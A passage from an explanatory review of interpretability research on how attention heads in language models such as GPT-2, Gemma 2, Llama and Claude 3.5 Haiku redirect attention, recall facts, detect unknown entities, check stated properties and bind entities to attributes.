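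In those sentences, S-inhibition head 8.6 wrote the feature at "to". This feature matches the same feature on the recipient, so although Wang and colleagues described the head as steering attention away from the subject, it can also be described as steering attention towards the recipient. The two descriptions are hard to separate when there are only two names, because softmax responds to the difference between their scores. The signals that reach name mover 9.9 point in roughly opposite directions when the order of the names changes, much as the sign of Merullo's single direction determines which name the name mover avoids.

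### Parallel paths and a simpler solution

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) traced the connections leading to the name movers over 256 prompts. They kept only the directions that explained each attention score, usually 20 or fewer of the 64 and often two or three. A previous-token head mainly used one direction, while the duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, presumably because it has to check whether two tokens match in every respect.

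For most of the connections the researchers tested, removal made the model worse at the task and strengthening made it better, even though these edits barely changed the residual stream. Their trace also shows a lattice of connections among heads in layers 7, 8 and 9, so the pointer can reach the name movers by several paths. Two first-layer heads send signals to later layers, and removing these signals at the source did substantial damage, while removing them only from the inputs of particular later heads did less. A test that cuts one connection can therefore underestimate the importance of the signal that connection carries.

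A simpler network can do this task. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on six-token sequences with two names, one of them repeated. A one-layer model with one head gave each name a probability of about one half, but with two heads it was always right. One head wrote roughly the sum of the two names, and the other wrote roughly the correct name minus the wrong one, so adding their outputs cancels the wrong name.

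In a single-layer model, no head's output can redirect another head. Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, which learned composition. Removing query composition eliminated the model's accuracy, removing value composition reduced it by about 93%, and removing key composition reduced it by about 27%. Adhikari argues that circuits in broadly trained models may be complicated because the same heads serve many tasks. Every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, so the experiment doesn't show whether the small circuits would work on sequences left out of training.

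#### Evidence from newer models

Much of the detailed evidence on redirected attention comes from GPT-2 small, which dates from 2019. In a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads with a direct effect on the answer attended to neither name. Merullo and colleagues also studied Pythia-160M, but their method for calculating query and key composition does not work with the rotary embeddings that Pythia uses. Franco and colleagues' method, ACC++, handles these embeddings by first applying the rotation to the token vectors.

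They used it to trace the IOI task in Gemma-2 2B and in the multilingual model mGPT. In mGPT, English, Spanish, French and Portuguese sentences use many of the same heads, but some of the signals between those heads are specific to one language. The differences between circuits correlated with the genetic distance between languages (0.88), but four languages give only six pairs to compare.

The evidence for induction extends to Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the evidence for fuzzy induction extends to Claude 3.5 Haiku. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. It remains to be shown whether frontier models from 2026 redirect attention through equally narrow channels.

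### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers named the eight most influential of them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two attended more to the subject.

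Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might explain this self-repair, because it switches off random parts of a network during training, which would reward a model for having backups. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in models trained without dropout too. When they removed one attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers normally reduce the score of the most likely token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) further studies self-repair in attention layers.

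Self-repair makes it risky to judge a head by the effect of removing it. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference and removing it leads later heads to add 1.5 more, the measured effect is only 0.5. Researchers can limit this compensation by freezing attention weights. In the Aunt Sally experiment, doing so more than halved the number of heads that Kamath and colleagues had to steer.

Layers can also counteract one another without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, many layers partly reversed the output of the previous layer. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers was about −0.2, where 0 would mean no relation.

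Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B before passing it to the next layer. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it could make the next layer add back some of what was missing, especially in early layers. They note that this compensation may come from self-repair mechanisms unrelated to the correction they describe.

The next layer's correction depends on the direction of the change. If the layer responds to a small change $\Delta$ in a given direction by adding $\lambda\Delta$, the total change becomes $(1+\lambda)\Delta$. Many of the main directions of the earlier layer's output had $\lambda$ near −1, which erases the change, and others had $\lambda$ near 0.5, which strengthens it. A steered feature may therefore fade before a later head can match on it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this is one reason effective steering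 can require as much as ten times a feature's normal maximum.

They did not find this pattern in GPT-2. A signal that persists across several layers of GPT-2 small might not last as long in a newer model, which is another reason to be cautious about generalising from the IOI circuit.

### A head that attends to what doesn't belong

Luger and colleagues describe a head in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose attention patterns at first made little sense. It mostly attended between places and people, but not between the obvious pairs. From "Madrid", for example, it attended to Messi rather than Modrić, although Modrić played for Real Madrid.

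To test whether the head attends to the odd one out, the researchers generated 185 sentences, each listing five cities as being in one country when only four were. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. The researchers call this same-set suppression.

To see how the head works, Luger and colleagues computed its query for each country and its key for each city in short test phrases, then subtracted the average query or key to leave what was distinctive. The cosine similarity between a country's query and the keys of its own cities averaged −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have a positive similarity of +0.17, so the head's query and key matrices reverse the relation. The head can attend to a foreign city without detecting it directly, because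 it gives low scores to the cities that belong and softmax then shifts attention to whatever remains.

In natural text, the pattern was much less clear. In one passage about a trip to Zambia that mentioned Ivory Coast once, the head gave 87% of its attention from "Ivory" to an "a" in an unrelated phrase. QK attribution showed that the largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambia feature in the key, although the word "a" itself has nothing to do with Zambia.

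When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 87% to 8%. It was 10% with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, and the median for 51 other African countries was 27%. This supports the idea that the head suppresses matches within a set, but 27% is still far below 87%, so something else about Ivory Coast or its context must also have contributed.

The Zambia feature came from an earlier head, which attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit mentioned earlier. That head's OV circuit writes the Zambia features that the later head's keys contain. This is key composition, as in induction. Luger and colleagues found the connection by searching for heads that attend between the two tokens. They don't report removing the earlier head's output, which would directly test whether it caused the later head to attend to "a".

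## How a question about an entity retrieves a known fact

A capable model continues "The Colosseum is in the country of" with "Italy". The prompt never mentions Italy, so the model has to supply the country from what it learned in training, whereas in the kite example heads only had to move an answer that was already in the text. The model predicts "Italy" at "of", several tokens after "Colosseum".

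Researchers call "The Colosseum" the subject, "is in the country of" the relation and "Italy" the attribute. The model processes the subject without access to the relation, which comes later. It could retrieve many facts at "Colosseum", and later heads could then select one. Alternatively, heads could move the Colosseum's identity to "of", where an MLP layer could look up the country.

### Causal tracing

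To find out which internal states matter, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching that they call causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, under three conditions:

1. In the clean run, the model received a normal prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers recorded its activations.
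2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the subject's token vectors, which made the correct answer less likely.
3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back one clean activation at a chosen position and layer.

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. The recovery was surprising because the model still had to process the whole relation after that token.

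At the same position, restoring an MLP layer's output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention layer's output. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues also restored the residual stream while keeping later MLP outputs at that position corrupted. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect, so the prediction must depend on the MLP layers above them.

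"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposed that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. The paper also describes a further test, which changed the weights of a single middle MLP layer to insert a new fact, such as the Space Needle being in Paris. On a standard set of such edits, the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Later work found that editing weights elsewhere can also change a fact, so this result is weaker evidence for the proposal than it may seem.

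### Three steps from subject to answer

Causal tracing shows where useful information is located but not when it moves. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied its movement with attention knockout. They used about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly, in GPT-2 XL and in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Their account has three steps:

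1. Early MLP layers enrich the subject's last token with many facts about the subject.
2. Heads carry information about the relation to the last position.
3. Heads in higher layers attend from the last position to the subject and extract the attribute.

The knockout experiments support this order. Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the subject across nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. They blocked several layers together because information that cannot move in one layer may already have moved in the layer before. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

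#### What the subject's last token holds

Geva and colleagues examined the first step by converting the residual stream at the subject's last token into scores for every word-piece in the vocabulary. They counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring word-pieces also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. For Joe Montana, an American football player, the top word-pieces in layer 22 of GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback".

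The share of related word-pieces rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's initial token vectors. Removing the output of ten early MLP layers at this position in GPT-2 XL cut the share by about 88%, while removing the output of attention layers cut it by less than 30%. Reading a vector as vocabulary scores is only approximate, especially in early layers, but the removal test also suggests that MLP layers do most of the enrichment.

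#### How heads extract the attribute

For the third step, the researchers checked whether the top word-piece in an attention layer's output at the last position was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, this was true of at least one attention layer for 68% of prompts, compared with 31% for MLP layers. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the figure for attention layers to 30%.

In these cases, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens in the subject's residual stream, but first in the attention layer's output. The heads had therefore extracted one attribute from many rather than just copying whatever was strongest at the source.

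The heads themselves may store some of the facts. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose OV matrix linked one of the subject's tokens directly to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, such links were spread over 150 heads, some of which held hundreds. The term "router" doesn't fit these heads well, because their OV circuits supply part of the answer.

### Several weak contributions that add up

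The third step suggests that the relation determines which attribute a head retrieves. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) examined the attention layers of Pythia-2.8B and found that most heads are less precise than this. The model reaches the answer by adding several contributions, many of which also promote wrong answers.

They measured how much each source position adds, through a particular head, to the score of a possible answer. Leaving aside normalisation, the contribution of source $j$ to the score of token $t$ is

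$$\alpha_{ij}\,w_t^{\top}W_O W_V\,x_j$$

where $i$ is the last position and $w_t$ is the vector that converts the final residual stream into the score for $t$. This counts only the head's direct effect on the prediction, leaving out anything it does through later components.

Chughtai and colleagues classified heads by where their contribution to the correct answer comes from. If the subject's tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the relation's, the head is a subject head. If the relation contributes more than ten times as much, it is a relation head. The rest are mixed heads. For the Colosseum prompt, they behave roughly like this:

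| Type | Reads from | Promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Subject head | "Colosseum" | Italy, Rome |
| Relation head | "is in the country of" | Many countries, including Italy |
| Mixed head | Both | Italy, along with related places and other countries |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that subject heads add 3 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", while relation heads add 3 to the scores of "Italy" and "Spain". If these three are the only candidates, either group alone would give its two candidates a probability of 49% each. Together, the two groups give "Italy" a score of 6 and a probability of 91%, because it is the only candidate whose score both groups raise.

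The model's ranking for this prompt shows signs of both groups' influence. "Italy" came first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. In one mixed head, attention to the subject added 0.96 to the score of "Italy" and attention to the relation added 0.30. Attention to the subject also added 0.72 to the score of "Rome", although Rome is not a country.

#### Heads that answer a different question

Subject heads often extract attributes that are irrelevant to the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one head still promotes "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject changed with the relation in an interpretable way, all of them related to countries. One attends to the subject more when the expected answer is a country or city.

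Relation heads are equally unselective. For "plays the sport of", the most important head promotes sports but also "violin" and "ballet", apparently because it responds to things a person can play or do. MLP layers at the last position promote a similarly broad set of attributes.

This weakens the idea that a single head receives a question and retrieves its answer, but it does not refute the experiments on extraction. Geva and colleagues examined the combined output of all the heads in a layer, and "Italy" could rank first in that output even if no single head's output ranked it first.

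#### How much each part contributes

Subject heads contributed 18% of the answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares exclude a few components that worked against the answer. Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct effect on the prediction. For questions about where a landmark is, the model's prediction error rose by 250% without the subject heads' direct effect and by 710% without that of the relation heads. For questions about the main nutrient in a food, removing the relation heads' direct effect raised the error by only 11%.

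The study used 106 prompts covering ten relations, and its cutoff of ten between types of head is somewhat arbitrary. The researchers found all three types in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the larger Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia-6.9B also worked differently. One of its relation heads attended only to the relation, yet it promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham.

When the researchers stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every player. An earlier head must therefore have moved information about the player to the relation's tokens, which is an example of value composition.

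The direction of these steps may also help explain the reversal curse, the finding that training a model on "A is B" often fails to teach it "B is A". Such training strengthens the enrichment of A and the heads that extract B from it, but neither helps retrieve A from B. Chughtai and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation indirect.

### Which findings hold in newer models

The overall sequence holds in Gemma 2. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used activation patching on the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They found that early heads combine the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads then move attributes from there to the end of the prompt.

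The division of work between MLP and attention layers varies more across models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP layers are key to factual recall in GPT-based models, but finds that in Qwen-based models, factual associations are concentrated more in attention layers than in MLP layers.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on facts with one-token answers. Each Pythia head has its own keys and values, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set. Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance until accuracy had fallen by 80%. This took 50 to 135 removals in the Pythia models, on facts that all of them knew. It took only one in each Qwen2.5 model, although another passage in the paper gives eight for the smallest.

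These counts are not directly comparable. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 12 heads share two sets of keys and values, so removing one set affects six heads at once. The two families also differ in training, and Venkatesh notes that isolating the effect of the architecture would require matched models.

The single removal also probably does not show where the fact is retrieved. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the removal was in the first layer, where heads read only the initial token vectors, so they cannot extract an attribute from a subject that later layers have yet to enrich. These heads may instead supply something that almost every later computation needs, such as the connection between the parts of a name.

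When Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers in GPT-2 XL the initial vectors of the non-subject words, those layers extracted the answer in about 5% of prompts. When given those words' vectors from after the first layer, they extracted it in 59%. The Qwen2.5 results therefore show that recall depends heavily on the first layer, but they do little to test the three-step account in those models.

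### Questions that need two facts

Chughtai and colleagues give the example "The largest church in the world is located in the city of". A person would first identify the church and then recall its city. A transformer can do both steps in a single run only if it identifies the church early enough for later layers to recall the city.

Suppose a model has 48 layers, and the MLP layers that could look up the church's city are all below layer 25. If the church's identity becomes available only in layer 30, those MLP layers have already run, and the model cannot return to them to retrieve the city, even though they store it. Biran and colleagues (2024) argue in *Hopping Too Late* that two-hop questions can fail because information arrives too late for such a lookup.

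Writing down the name of the church first avoids the problem, because the name then passes through every layer from the beginning.

However, a correct answer doesn't prove that the model combined two facts. To complete "The capital of the country that contains the Colosseum is", the model could first find Italy and then its capital. But heads in Pythia-2.8B extract "Rome" directly from "Colosseum", and relation heads would promote capital cities, so adding their outputs might be enough. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that addition may explain some answers to such questions, but they did not test this.

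### Features for known and unknown entities

A model can also receive a question about an entity it knows nothing about. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that distinguish unknown entities from known ones. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 about their attributes. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the entities in between.

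They then used existing SAEs to inspect the last token of each name. For every feature, they measured how often it was active on known and on unknown entities, and took the difference. They scored each feature by its smallest difference across the four entity types and selected the features with the highest scores, so a feature that worked only for films would score badly. The best features were in the middle layers.

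In the 2-billion-parameter model, a "known entity" feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and an "unknown entity" feature on the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The same pair distinguishes the film "12 Angry Men" from the invented "20 Angry Men". The researchers also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown entity" feature was active on 53% of the titles and the "known entity" feature on 6%.

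These features do not seem to simply record whether a name was easy to predict from the words before it. Ferrando and colleagues compared the features' activations with the probability the model gave each token in ordinary web text, and found correlations below 0.07 in all three of their models, which also included Llama 3.1 8B.

#### Effects on attention

Two heads in layers 18 and 20 of the smaller Gemma 2 model extract attributes for all four types of entity. For example, they extract "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA" from the basketball player Kawhi Leonard. From the last position of the prompt, both heads attend more to a known entity than to an unknown one.

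Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the entity features cause this difference by steering the last token of the name. Adding the "unknown entity" feature made the heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew the entity. Adding the "known entity" feature made them attend more. The researchers did not steer the later position that produced the query, so they attribute the change to the keys.

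To rule out a general effect of steering, they compared each entity feature with ten random SAE features at the same layer and strength. They measured average attention to the name across later heads. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons gave a statistically significant difference in the expected direction:

| Model | "Known" feature raises attention | "Unknown" feature lowers attention |
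|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 10 |

The exception is Gemma 2 9B, where the best "unknown entity" feature had little effect. The second-best feature lowered attention in nine of the ten comparisons, so the model may represent unknown entities differently.

These features change how much the heads read from the only entity in the question, whereas a query that chooses between two names changes which one they read from.

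#### Effects on answers and refusals

The chat version of Gemma 2 sometimes refuses to answer a question, saying it lacks the information. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. Adding the "unknown entity" feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100%, and adding the "known entity" feature lowered it slightly. When they changed the model's weights so that no component could write the "unknown entity" feature, refusals fell sharply.

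Steering could also change individual answers. The model at first declined to say when Wilson Brown, a made-up player, was born, but adding the "known entity" feature made it invent an answer. Adding the "unknown entity" feature made it refuse to answer a question about a well-known basketball player.

The researchers found these features in the base model, before the additional training that teaches a chat model to decline such questions, so that training apparently made use of an existing distinction. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama, and adding Llama's "known entity" feature did not reduce refusals.

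The refusal experiments needed a steering vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector. If this vector is at right angles to the original content, normalisation reduces that content to about 45% of its former strength. In one series of tests, the unsteered model gave Berlin as the birthplace of a player named Leo Barnhorst. At a steering strength of 200 it produced a refusal, and from about 700 its replies began to break down. The main experiments used strengths of 400 to 550.

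The experiments do not establish that the model refuses because its heads no longer attend to the name. Ferrando and colleagues changed refusals by steering both the name and the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. A feature added at those end tokens could encourage a refusal without affecting attention to the name. In Gemma 2 9B, the best "unknown entity" feature also had a similar, though weaker, effect on refusals while barely lowering attention. Steering only the name while freezing the attention weights would test the connection more directly.

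### Heads that check a stated property

Sometimes the question states a property, and the model has to judge whether it is right. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model recalls the banana's colour and compares it with the one in the question, as they had expected.

Features at "banana" strongly influenced a feature for plausible properties of things at "yellow" and a feature for discordant statements at "red". The features at "banana" differed somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the different results. Different heads carried their influence in the two cases. Kamath and colleagues call them concordance heads for yellow and discordance heads for red.

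QK attribution showed how the model selects between them. The query contains features for the colour, and the key contains features for the banana. Each pair of features affects the two groups of heads in opposite ways:

| Pair of features | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and banana | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
| Red and banana | Lowers the score | Raises the score |

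Suppose a match gives "banana" a score of 2 in a concordance head and −2 in a discordance head, and the only other source has a score of 0 in both. The concordance head then gives "banana" 88% of its attention, and the discordance head gives it 12%. A mismatch reverses these figures. The concordance head's OV circuit turns information about the banana into the "plausible properties" feature, while the discordance head's OV circuit turns it into the "discordant statements" feature. Later components convert these features into an answer.

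The same opposition appears in the heads' weights. The eigenvalues of the QK matrix are mostly positive for concordance heads, so similar content at the two positions generally raises their attention score. They are mostly negative for discordance heads, where similar content generally lowers it. The head that picks out a foreign city in a list also scores related items lower, but the result is a choice between cities.

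#### Turning Yes into No

Kamath and colleagues tested this explanation on the yellow question by steering only the queries of these heads, weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one. The concordance heads then attended less from "yellow" to "banana", and the discordance heads attended more. A moderate amount of steering changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Since the text still contained "yellow" and the keys and values at "banana" had not changed, the new answer must have come from the change in attention.

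Directly scaling the output of a single head from either group could also reverse the answer, and scaling several together had a stronger effect. Turning "No" into "Yes" with concordance heads took more scaling than turning "Yes" into "No" with discordance heads.

One possible explanation is that an answer has to pass several checks to be accepted as correct, so one clear failure is enough to reject it. A person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without calculating the product, because the answer given is far too large and is odd. Different concordance heads may each check one such property, but the researchers present this only as a possible interpretation.

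#### The sum 18 + 5 = 23

The same heads also help check arithmetic. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether 18+5=23, and "No" when asked whether 18+6=23. At "23", the query contains features for numbers separated by an interval of 5. These match the key at "5", which raises the attention of the concordance heads and lowers that of the discordance heads. With "6", both effects are reversed.

When the model checks whether a sum equals 23, it appears to recognise that 18 and 23 are five apart and to test whether the second number in the sum matches that difference. Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that it first calculates the sum and then compares it with 23. A model may therefore use different mechanisms to produce an answer and to verify one.

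The attention of these heads mostly reflects a comparison between query and key. There is only one banana and one second number, so the heads do not have to choose between candidates, and "router" is a poor description of their role in these prompts. The researchers call their conclusions preliminary because they do not yet know which other properties the heads can check or exactly what their OV circuits read from the source.

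## How models keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity

In the example of Alice's violin and Omar's kite, only the prompt specifies who owns what. Features for two people, two objects and ownership are not enough to complete "The kite belongs to", because the same features would be active if Alice owned the kite. The model also has to record which person goes with which object, which researchers call binding.

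Most experiments on binding use artificial prompts that list several entities of the same kind, each with an attribute, followed by a question about one of the entities. The pairings are arbitrary, so general knowledge doesn't help the model answer.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model marks both members of a pair with the same internal tag, which they call a binding ID. In their main task, a prompt says that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. According to the hypothesis, the model handles this in three steps:

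1. It adds tag 0 to its internal states at "Alice" and "France".
2. It adds tag 1 to its internal states at "Bob" and "Thailand".
3. When the question mentions Bob, it retrieves the attribute with Bob's tag, which is "Thailand", and answers "Bangkok".

The tag depends on the pair's place in the list and not on the particular names or countries. Feng and Steinhardt also proposed that the model simply adds the tag to the content:

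$$Z_{E_k} = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

$Z_{E_k}$ is the model's residual stream at every layer at the entity of pair $k$, and $Z_{A_k}$ is the same at the attribute. The vectors $f_E(e)$ and $f_A(a)$ represent the entity and attribute themselves, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ represent the tag.

#### Replacing the content

If this is right, patching in a new attribute from the same place in another prompt should leave the tag unchanged. Feng and Steinhardt tested this in LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta. They replaced the state at the first country with the corresponding state from a different prompt, and froze the states at the later names and countries so that the change could not spread to them.

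The model then gave the new country's capital when asked about the first person, and its answer about the second person stayed the same. When the researchers replaced both the person and the country, the model gave the new country's capital when asked about the new person. When asked about the person they had removed, it gave all the options roughly equal probabilities.

#### Exchanging the tags

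A stricter test changes the tags without changing the content. Feng and Steinhardt could not measure a tag directly, so they estimated the difference between two tags. They averaged the state at the second country over 500 samples and subtracted the average state at the first country. The content of the countries cancels out, leaving approximately $b_A(1)-b_A(0)$. Adding this vector at the first country and subtracting it at the second should swap the two tags. The same procedure works for the people.

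The table shows how often the model answered according to the original text:

| Tags exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The measure compares only the attributes in the prompt, so accuracy near zero means the model chose the other person's city. Swapping both sets of tags made them match again, which restored the original answers. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher.

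The modified bindings also affected further reasoning. In a harder task, LLaMA-65B had to work out which capital a person lived in and then look up a colour the prompt linked to that city. Exchanging one set of tags lowered accuracy from 73–79% to about 25%, and exchanging both brought it back to 71–77%.

#### How general the tags are

Tags from one task often work in another. Using prompts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt erased the differences between the tags, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33%). They then added differences estimated from other tasks:

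| Source of the tags | Accuracy on the capitals task |
|---|---|
| Capitals task itself | 88% |
| All people first, then all countries | 87% |
| People and foods | 80% |
| Colours and shapes | 71% |
| People and short biographies | 47% |
| Random vectors | 31% |

The second task uses sentences such as "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively". All four names are in the same sentence, so the tags there cannot just record which sentence a word belongs to.

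The tags also seem to occupy a continuous space. Feng and Steinhardt made new tags by combining existing ones. LLaMA-13B confused two pairs when their tags were close together and reliably distinguished them when the tags were far apart. They speculated that certain attention heads compare the tags, since an attention score can measure how close two vectors are, but they did not look for these heads.

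Models do not always use binding IDs. Feng and Steinhardt found an exception in Tulu-13B when they gave it multiple-choice options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before the question. They swapped the two letters in a second prompt and copied only its states at the end of each option into the first. This almost completely reversed which letter the model matched with which option, although the text at those tokens and each option's place in the list were the same in both prompts. The binding IDs should therefore have been the same too, so the states must have contained the letters themselves, which the researchers call direct binding.

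### Order as a tag

Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether the tag is just a token's position in the text. LLaMA uses rotary position embeddings, so they could change the position at which later components read a state. Swapping the positions of the two people's states barely changed the answers. Countries with later apparent positions became somewhat more likely whichever person the question was about, which the researchers treat as a general bias.

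*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) found that a low-dimensional subspace mainly encodes the order of the pairs, and that changing activations in this subspace changes which attribute the model binds to which entity. In the kite example, "Omar" and the first "kite" would both encode "second". This is compatible with the position experiment, because earlier layers had written the order into the residual stream before Feng and Steinhardt moved the states, so the order moved with them.

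Dai and colleagues studied only questions that name an entity and ask for its attribute. They did not identify which components produce or use the ordering subspace.

According to *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026), Davies and colleagues traced variable binding in LLaMA-13B to nine attention heads and one MLP layer, out of 1,640 components. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) identified an entity-tracking circuit in a language model and in versions of it trained further, including on mathematics.

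Mostly the same circuit performed the task in every version of the model, and it tracked the position of the correct entity. When the researchers ran the original model's circuit inside the versions with further training, it outperformed the whole original model. They attribute most of the improvement to better use of positional information. Further training therefore seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism instead of creating a new one.

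### Lookbacks

A tag is useful only if a later component can match it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe how attention does this. They call the mechanism a lookback, and it has four steps:

1. A source token holds a reference, such as "second character".
2. An attention head copies the reference to a token whose content may be needed later. This copy is the address, and the content beside it is the payload.
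3. Attention also copies the reference to a token near the end of the text, where the model will need the answer. This copy is the pointer.
4. At that later token, the pointer produces a query that matches the key produced by the address. A head attends to the address and copies the payload.

The pointer and address therefore work through the QK circuit, while the payload moves through the OV circuit. This combines query and key composition.

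A lookback resembles induction, except that attention has to copy the reference to both of the positions being matched. In induction, attention copies to only one, because the repeated word is already at the other.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn lookbacks because they process the text before the question is available. A model can store facts with addresses as it processes the text, and build the pointer only when it reaches the question.

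#### From an order to a drink

The researchers used short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. Suppose Bob fills the first with beer and Carla fills the second with coffee, and the question asks what Carla believes is in the second container. Answering takes two lookbacks, one after the other:

| | Binding lookback | Answer lookback |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer, at the last token | Order of the character and container in the question | Order of the drink |
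| Address, at the drink | Order of its character and container | Order of the drink |
| Payload | Order of the drink | The drink itself |

The model first retrieves "second drink", then uses it to retrieve "coffee". Prakash and colleagues tested each part in Llama-3-70B-Instruct with 80 cases per experiment, all based on stories the model had answered questions about correctly.

They tested the answer lookback with another story, which reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks. The correct answer for this story was "tea", its first drink. When they copied the last token's state from this story into the original run after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in every case, so the last token must have held the drink itself by then.

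Between layers 34 and 52, the same intervention made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied state evidently held "first drink", which was beer in the original story. This is particularly good evidence for a pointer, because neither copying an answer nor disrupting the model would reliably produce "beer". The result also suggests that the heads that fetch the drink are between layers 52 and 56.

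To test the addresses, the researchers made a second version of the story with the two filling sentences in reverse order. They then replaced the state at each drink in the original run with the state at the same drink in the reversed story, which changed the order information but kept the word the same. When they did this in layers 33 to 38, the model usually gave the other character's drink.

They also changed the source references by patching the characters and containers in layers 20 to 34. This switched the answer only when they froze the states at the drinks. Without freezing, the pointer and the address both changed, so the two still matched and the answer stayed the same. An experimenter who changed the source without freezing those states could wrongly conclude that the model does not use it.

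#### When one character can see another

Some of the stories also say whether one character can see the other's actions. If Carla can't see what Bob does, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what she believes is in his container. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model gives the sentence about visibility its own tag and later uses a lookback to retrieve information about the observed character.

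They took the states of that sentence from a version in which Carla can see Bob. Patching these states in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Patching the question and answer tokens instead had this effect only after layer 31. In layers 24 to 31, only patching both together changed the answer. A lookback would explain this, because changing only the address or only the pointer would stop them from matching. With only two characters, the experiment could not show exactly what information the lookback retrieves.

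### Three routes to the same box

Several of these experiments involve only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, note that in earlier work with seven pairs, the order alone predicted the model's behaviour poorly. They tested lists of up to 20 groups and found three routes by which a model retrieves an answer:

- The positional route uses the group's place in the list, such as "fourth pair".
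- The lexical route uses the identity of the thing in the question, such as "rock".
- The reflexive route uses a pointer to the answer's own token, such as "N", which the model has found in an earlier step.

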